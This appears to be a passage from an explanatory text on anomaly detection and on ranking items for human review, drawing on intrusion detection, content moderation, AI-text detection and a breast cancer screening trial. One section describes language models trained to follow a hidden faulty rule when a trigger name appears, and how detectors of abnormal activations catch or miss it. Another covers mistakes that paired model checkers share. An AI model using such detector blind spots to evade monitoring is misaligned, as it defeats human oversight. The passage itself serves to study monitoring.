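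Attacks are also very rare compared with ordinary traffic. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two attacks. Even if a detector flags all 20, a false-alarm rate of 1% adds about 10,000 false alarms, so only 0.2% of the flags are right. For two-thirds of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.001%, or about 10 false alarms a day. If the detector catches only 70% of the attack records at that rate, 58% of its flags are right.

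Axelsson's argument applies to any detector, whether or not it uses labels. Labels can help by lowering the false-alarm rate or raising the share of attacks caught. Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, measured this with a method that draws a sphere around the data and scores each item by

f(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²,

where φ(x) is the item's features, c is the centre of the sphere and R is its radius. Items with a positive score lie outside the sphere and count as anomalies. The ordinary version uses no labels. Görnitz and colleagues added penalties for labelled attacks inside the sphere and for labelled ordinary items outside it.

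The researchers used ten days of web traffic from a research institute and 27 kinds of attack that they generated themselves. They represented each connection by which three-character sequences it contained. No kind of attack appeared in both the training and the test data. The score was the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%, scaled so that 100% is perfect.

On ordinary attacks, labels made no significant difference, because the attacks already looked unlike normal traffic. The researchers then disguised the attacks by adding common web headers. The score without labels dropped to 70%, while the version with labels separated attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly once 15% to 25% of the training data was labeled. With a better choice of which connections to label, about 30 of the 1,000 training connections (3%) were enough.

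The astronomers' method always shows the expert the top-ranked item. Görnitz and colleagues instead asked for labels on connections close to the surface of the sphere, where the detector was least certain, and in areas with few known ordinary connections. They chose these to improve the detector as much as possible, even if fewer of the labelled items turned out to be attacks.

The labels helped with kinds of attack that were absent from training. But every attack had the same sort of disguise, so the detector may have learned to recognise the disguise. Attacks also made up 27 of the 822 test connections, a far higher share than in real traffic. A detector that caught all 27 with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 8 false alarms, so 77% of its flags would be right. In Axelsson's example, where attacks are much rarer, only 0.2% of the same detector's flags would be right.

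### Unusual activity inside language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies a novelty score to a language model's internal activations. Researchers hope that a model that reaches an answer in an abnormal way will have abnormal activations, so that the answer can be flagged even if a supervisor can't tell whether it is right.

To test a novelty detector, researchers need a model that sometimes behaves abnormally in a known way. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. A detector trained only on Alice prompts can then do well just by detecting the changed name.

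Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder by using 16 names for each role. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the "Alice" names and tested them on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. They compared results with the old and new names for one of the two language models. The additional names made detection worse on many tasks, often by a large margin, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name.

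The table shows AUROCs for four of the tasks, averaged over the detectors, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Squaring | 0.962 (0.976) | 0.971 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

Detection was excellent on arithmetic but close to guessing on sentiment, even though both models had learned the faulty rule for sentiment. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Some of the other poor results for Llama occurred because the model never learned the faulty rule, so there was nothing to detect. The population task was also flawed because the correct answer was almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, so even normal test questions looked new.

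The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, because the two roles agree on some questions. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the average AUROC was 0.828 on those questions and 0.790 on questions where the roles differ, so the detector detected the "Bob" setting about as well when the answer was correct as when it was wrong. Flags on correct answers are false alarms for a supervisor who wants to find wrong ones.

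Labels for a related attribute were less useful than novelty detection. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements, hoping it would also detect the faulty rules. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, against 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance, which was fitted only to normal examples. A faulty rule for addition probably has little in common with a popular misconception, which would explain the probe's lower score.

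### What a labelled search can miss

Even labels for the right attribute may not cover every form it takes. Görnitz and colleagues showed this with artificial data where the training set had one group of anomalies and the test set had two more. Standard classifiers trained on the labels missed the new groups and did worse than the sphere trained without labels, which itself detected only about 40% of the anomalies. The sphere trained with labels did best. It still flagged everything far from normal data, and the labels only adjusted its boundary.

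Rogers, Lintott and colleagues (2024), in *The weird and the wonderful in our Solar System*, found that novelty detectors can be equally specialised. They added artificial anomalies to a simulated catalogue of asteroids, described by their orbits and colours, and tested nine detectors. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most anomalies and most of its flags are right. A nearest-neighbour detector was the best at finding isolated objects, scoring 0.62, but scored 0.00 on anomalies that formed new groups, whose members have each other as close neighbours. An isolation forest scored 0.37 on the isolated objects and 0.78 on the groups.

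Rogers and colleagues then trained a classifier on labelled examples of the isolated objects. It needed 40 labelled anomalies to reach 95% of the F1 score of the best novelty detector, which used nearest neighbours, and 57 to reach 95% of its accuracy. Only 0.8% of the objects were anomalies of this type, so someone checking objects at random would have to look at about 7,000 to find 57. Rogers and colleagues suggest using a novelty detector to find the first examples, but each type of anomaly needs its own labels, and the expert will see only the types the detector ranks highly.

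Feedback can also cause a detector to miss interesting objects. In the supernova catalogue, the plain isolation forest found 6 anomalies and the version with feedback found 11, but only one object was on both lists. The specialists had named superluminous supernovae, which are at least ten times brighter than normal ones, as a target in advance. The plain forest found three of them, and the version with feedback found none. The early verdicts probably lowered the weight of leaves that those three supernovae shared with ordinary objects.

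A search can stay broader if the expert accepts anything interesting instead of one type of object. Sreejith and Nichol tried this with 10,000 galaxy images, and Sreejith inspected them all. Protege chose the first 1,800, and PineForest used the resulting labels to choose the rest. The search produced 799 unusual objects, which the researchers sorted into categories only afterwards. After a second inspection, 29 still looked like gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy. Nine of these were missing from the published lens catalogues the researchers checked. These nine remain candidates because images alone can be misleading. Another candidate from the search was already in a catalogue, but later measurements suggested that it was two galaxies that happened to line up.

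## How can confidence decide what people review first?

A large service receives far more messages than people can check. The number or share they can check is the review budget, and an operator can use a detector's scores to choose which messages to spend it on. The best order depends on the purpose of the review, which may be to find harmful messages, correct a system that removes messages automatically, or collect labels that improve the detector.

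### Three purposes, three orders

If a detector gives each message an accurate probability q of being harmful, the expected number of harmful messages in a batch is the sum of their q values. An operator who wants to find as many as possible should therefore review the messages with the highest q first. If some kinds of harm are worse than others, the operator can multiply q by the severity before ranking.

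Now suppose the system removes every message with a q of at least 0.5 and lets the others through. A review helps only if it changes the decision. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the expected cost of leaving a message to the system is

F × (1 − q) if the system removes it, and M × q if the system lets it through.

A reviewer who is always right saves that cost. The table shows what one review achieves on average for four messages.

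| Probability of harm | Automatic decision | Harmful messages found | Mistakes corrected | Cost saved if F = 1 and M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Remove | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | Remove | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | Remove | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | Let through | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

An operator who has time for two reviews and wants to find harmful messages should check those at 0.95 and 0.80, which finds 1.75 harmful messages on average. If the goal is to correct the system's mistakes, the operator should check the messages at 0.80 and 0.50. That corrects 0.70 mistakes on average, compared with 0.25 for the first pair, because the system is ten times as likely to be wrong about the message at 0.50 as about the one at 0.95.

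When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the message at 0.10 should be reviewed first, even though the system's decision is 90% likely to be right. Lowering the removal threshold to 1/11, the best value for this ratio, would hardly change the message's priority, because the system would then remove it at an expected loss of 0.90, counting a false alarm as 1. Under Chow's rule, a message is reviewed when its expected loss exceeds the loss assigned to a review. An operator with a fixed amount of time instead starts with the messages that have the highest expected loss and works down until time runs out.

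When review is meant to improve the detector, a message is worth reviewing only to the extent that its label would improve the detector. Messages the detector is uncertain about are often useful to label, but labeling ten near-copies of one message helps little more than labeling the first. Active anomaly detection retrains the detector after each label, which helps only partly if the next item resembles the last.

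*Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (Lee and Wagstaff, 2019) describes a method that avoids such repetition. It builds a compressed model of the images a person has already reviewed, then selects the image that this model reconstructs worst. After each selection it updates the model, so similar images move down the list. It also shows the reviewer which content was new, because Lee and Wagstaff argue that a reviewer may not otherwise know what makes an image unusual. For a photograph of a yellow daisy, the best reconstruction looked like a pile of yellow lemons, and the part the model could not reconstruct emphasised the flower's dark centre and the fine texture of its petals. The method is suited to finding new kinds of content rather than known kinds of harm.

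### When unrelated messages fill the queue

Ranking by probability works less well when messages with the same score are not equally likely to be harmful. In the earlier example, 600 messages scored about 0.9. Of these, 400 were support chats, 360 of them harmful, and the other 200 were harmless unrelated messages. Since 60% of the 600 are harmful, an operator with time to review 300 of them would find about 180 harmful messages.

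Suppose a relevance check sets aside 80% of the unrelated messages and, by mistake, 5% of the support chats.

| | Support chats | Unrelated messages | Total | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the queue | 380 | 40 | 420 | 342 (81%) |
| Set aside | 20 | 160 | 180 | 18 (10%) |

With the same 300 reviews, the operator now finds about 244 harmful messages (300 × 342 / 420). That is 64 more than before, with no improvement in the harm detector.

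The relevance check also sets aside 18 harmful chats. An operator with time for more than 570 reviews would find fewer harmful messages by discarding everything the check sets aside than by not using the check. Moving those messages to the end of the queue avoids this loss. The calculation also assumes that the check is equally likely to set aside harmful and harmless chats, and that no unrelated message is harmful. If threats tend to have unusual wording, the check will set aside more of them.

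The order reverses if the system removes all 600 messages automatically and the operator wants to correct its mistakes. Reviewing the 180 messages set aside would correct 162 false alarms, while reviewing a random 180 of the 600 would correct only about 72.

### Uncertainty or toxicity in comment moderation

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two orders for reviewing online comments. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic.

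One queue ranked comments by their probability p of being toxic. The other ranked them by p(1 − p), an uncertainty score that is highest when p is 0.5. Moderators checked between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, and the classifier decided the rest. The moderators were simulated and always right, so

combined accuracy = classifier accuracy + α × review efficiency,

where α is the share of comments reviewed and review efficiency is the share of reviews that correct a mistake. A standard classifier labelled 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments correctly. If moderators checked 5% of the comments and the classifier was wrong on 40% of those, the combined accuracy would be 94.3%.

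Ranking by uncertainty gave the combined system a higher AUROC at every level of review capacity. The gain was only about 0.01, but on the Wikipedia comments it was larger than the gain from any change of classifier. Kivlichan and colleagues also report that review efficiency rose by more than 30 percentage points.

Ranking by uncertainty didn't give higher accuracy at every review budget. On the Wikipedia comments, ranking by toxicity did better once moderators checked more than about 10%. On the news comments, it did better from about 5% for classifiers trained with the standard loss. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that the classifiers made more false positives than false negatives, so moderators eventually caught more errors by working through the comments rated most toxic. If the probabilities had been accurate and the decision threshold had been 0.5, ranking by uncertainty would have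 corrected at least as many mistakes as any other order. The reversal therefore suggests that the classifiers were overconfident about comments they labelled toxic.

Uncertainty remained useful on comments that were unfamiliar but still belonged to the task. The standard classifier's AUROC for detecting toxicity fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news sites, but its uncertainty distinguished wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94.

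The best order also depends on what happens to a comment that nobody reviews. If a site removes comments only after a moderator approves the removal, a threat with a toxicity probability of 0.99 stays online until someone reviews it. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest a queue that mixes highly toxic and highly uncertain comments for these sites, but they didn't test such a queue.

### Leaving confident decisions to the machine

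An operator can also set a confidence threshold instead of a budget and have people check everything that scores below it. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a detector that labels each peer review of a scientific paper as human-written, AI-generated, or human-written and then polished by a language model. Besides wording, the detector measures how closely the review's claims match those in AI-generated reviews of the same paper, because language models tend to make similar points.

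With a threshold of 0.80, the detector classified 79% of the peer reviews automatically and was right on 94.7% of those. Without a threshold, its accuracy was about 88%, estimated from its results for each label and the number of peer reviews in each group. Out of 1,000 peer reviews, it would mislabel about 123, including 42 of the 790 classified automatically and 81 of the 210 sent to people. Nearly 40% of the manual checks would therefore correct a mistake, compared with 12% if people checked a random selection.

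A single threshold treats all mistakes alike, although falsely accusing someone of using AI is worse than labelling a human-written review as polished. The detector labelled only 0.66% of human-written reviews as AI-generated, but 35% as polished. An operator worried mainly about false accusations could have a person check every "AI-generated" label and accept the other labels at lower confidence.

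The 94.7% applies to peer reviews from the four language models used in training. On reviews from three unfamiliar models, the share of AI-generated reviews that the detector caught fell from 91% to 67%, and to 65% when the prompts also changed. It labelled most of the missed reviews as polished human work. People will not check any that it mislabels with confidence above 0.80.

A higher threshold improves accuracy only if the more confident decisions are at least as accurate as those it sends to people. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states this as an exact condition. Accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, for every pair of confidence levels a < b,

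accuracy for confidence from a up to b ≤ accuracy for confidence of b or more.

This is because accuracy above a is a weighted average of these two accuracies, so removing the lower band raises the average if that band is less accurate. A band that breaks the condition is an inversion zone. The earlier example with cats, dogs and aeroplanes contains one. Photographs with confidence from 0.90 up to 0.95 had wrong labels slightly less often (11 of 30, or 36.7%) than those with higher confidence (25 of 65, or 38.5%).

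An operator can look for inversion zones by grouping labelled examples by confidence. Doku found none in a test that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily across five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. But a system without inversion zones isn't necessarily useful. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 93%, but only 3% of the stays could be assigned automatically.

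The condition failed when people's preferences changed over time. Doku predicted film ratings and used the number of past ratings for the user and the film as a confidence score. For new users, withholding the least certain 25% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For later ratings, withholding 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. A long rating history gives a prediction a high confidence score even if the user's taste has changed.

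Updating the thresholds with recent data didn't help, because the number of past ratings doesn't show whose taste has changed. Using disagreement among five models to choose which predictions to withhold worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 when Doku withheld 25% of them. The evidence for failure comes mainly from this one film collection, and Doku ran all the tests on past data, not in a working system.

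### Mistakes that two models share

Some systems use two models and send an item to a person only when they disagree. Mistakes that both models make never reach anyone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied these shared mistakes with pairs of language models judging whether claims were true. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

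p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.28, the average for one type of probe in the study, that rises to about 8.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five collections of claims, using a probe on each model. They ranked the claims that both probes in a pair accepted by how close the less certain probe was to its decision boundary, closest first. Among the first 10% of these claims, 23.2% were false, compared with 10.2% overall. At those rates, reviewing the first 100 of 1,000 accepted claims would find about 23 of the 102 false ones, while reviewing 100 at random would find about 10. The ranked review would still leave about 79 false claims undetected.

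The table compares this ranking with several alternatives, giving each one's AUROC for separating false claims from true ones among those that both probes accepted. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is a fitted linear classifier.

| Ranking method | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the decision boundary | 0.705 | 0.773 |
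| Detector trained on labelled shared mistakes from the same collection | 0.824 | 0.728 |
| Detector trained on labelled shared mistakes from other collections | 0.641 | 0.657 |
| Novelty of the activations | 0.626 | 0.571 |

Closeness to the boundary needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, yet it beat detectors trained on other collections. The novelty score did well on simple factual statements (AUROC 0.889 for mass-mean probes and 0.866 for logistic ones) but was close to chance on claims based on yes-or-no questions (0.496 and 0.526).

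Using a second model from a different family did little to prevent shared mistakes. With mass-mean probes, pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With logistic probes, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes directly on data similar to what the models will receive.

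### Confident misses below the line

None of these rankings shows how many mistakes are among the items that nobody reviews. A threat that the harm detector scores at 0.02 falls near the end of the queue whether messages are ranked by probability or by uncertainty. The success rate among reviewed messages can be high even if many such threats are missed.

An operator can estimate how many harmful messages fall below the line by reviewing a random sample of the messages there. If a share r of those messages is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so finding no harmful messages in 300 puts the rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no harmful messages, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages.

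A rate below 1% can still mean many missed harmful messages. If 600 of 10,000 messages score about 0.9, the other 9,400 are below the line. One per cent of those is 94, so the 360 harmful messages above the line could be as little as 79% of all harmful messages.

If reviewers find harmful messages in the sample, they can estimate the rate instead of only setting an upper limit on it. If they find 3 in 300, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 270 harmful messages among the 9,400. The estimate applies only to the period the sample came from, and new kinds of message may change the rate. The sample can also supply training examples of harm that the detector misses, which a queue ranked by the detector's own scores rarely does.

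Sampling evenly from all messages below the line can waste effort, because those just below it are usually more likely to be harmful than those far below it. The operator can sample several score ranges separately and weight each result by the number of messages in that range. Some reviews should still cover the lowest-scoring messages, because they include the classifier's most confident misses.

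### A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

Random samples of this size are of little use when cases are extremely rare, as in breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial measured missed cancers by following women for two years. It randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system's risk score determined how many radiologists read each one. Two radiologists read mammograms with the highest score, 10, and one read those with scores from 1 to 9.

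*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports an interim analysis of about 80,000 women. Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI-supported group than in the standard group, and found 244 cancers compared with 203. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Most of the cancers in the AI-supported group were in the small share of mammograms with the highest score.

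| Risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |

At the rate in the bottom row, a random sample of 300 mammograms would contain no detectable cancer about 94% of the time. The table also leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had the highest score, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose later, before the next screening or within two years. More than half of them therefore had scores for which the trial would have used only one reader.

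The final results, from 105,915 women, include these later diagnoses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard screening, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval is below the limit of 1.20 that the trial had set in advance, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. It did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers, because the interval includes 1. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer had a correct negative result.

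This is much stronger evidence than a simulation with perfect reviewers, because real radiologists made the decisions and the follow-up measured what they missed. But besides allocating readers, the AI system marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, which may explain some of the extra cancers found. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that it is safe to leave low-scoring ones to the AI system. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

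A different test can find some of what the first review misses. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which an AI system selected high-risk women from those with negative mammograms. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an MRI. This approach depends on the AI system's ranking, so it can't find cancers in women whose risk the system underestimates.

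### Reviewers who defer to the score

A review corrects nothing if the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. Suppose reviewers leave a share d of the machine's mistakes uncorrected and never overturn a correct decision. The combined accuracy is then

classifier accuracy + α × review efficiency × (1 − d).

If the machine is wrong on 40 of 100 reviewed items and reviewers accept half of those errors (d = 0.5), they correct only 20. Kivlichan and colleagues simulate moderators who never defer to the machine (d = 0), and note that real moderators may bring further difficulties. Reviewers probably agree more often with the machine when it displays a score of 0.98 than when it displays 0.5, so they may be least likely to correct confident mistakes, which an uncertainty ranking also places last.

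The radiologists in the Swedish trial saw the risk score for every mammogram. Lång and colleagues showed them the scores because they expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. But a low score could also lead a radiologist to overlook a visible cancer because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

The radiologists don't seem to have simply followed the scores. They were told to call women back for further tests if the mammogram was in the highest-risk 1%, unless it was an obvious false positive. They called back only 189 of the 490 women in that group, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Lång and colleagues point to the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores caused no harmful bias. That evidence is limited because deference to low scores would cause missed cancers, not false positives. The later finding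 on interval cancers is more relevant, and it is reassuring. But no group of radiologists used the same allocation with the scores hidden, so the trial can't measure how much the scores influenced them. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could grow if studies keep showing that it is safe.

To guard against deference, reviewers can form a judgement before they see the machine's advice. In the trial, radiologists first read each mammogram without the marks on suspicious areas, although they could see the overall score from the start. Lång and colleagues also mention the option of showing AI information only when radiologists meet to discuss difficult cases. An operator could measure deference by showing the score for a random half of the reviewed items and comparing how often reviewers disagree with the machine in each half.

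Hiding the score matters most for the random sample below the line. If reviewers know that every message in it scored low, they may miss the harmful ones, and the detector will look better than it is. Mixing in high-scoring messages prevents reviewers from guessing the scores. Reviewers will still make mistakes, and if they recognise only 70% of harmful messages, finding none in 300 puts the true rate below about 1.4%, rather than the 1% that would apply if they recognised them all.
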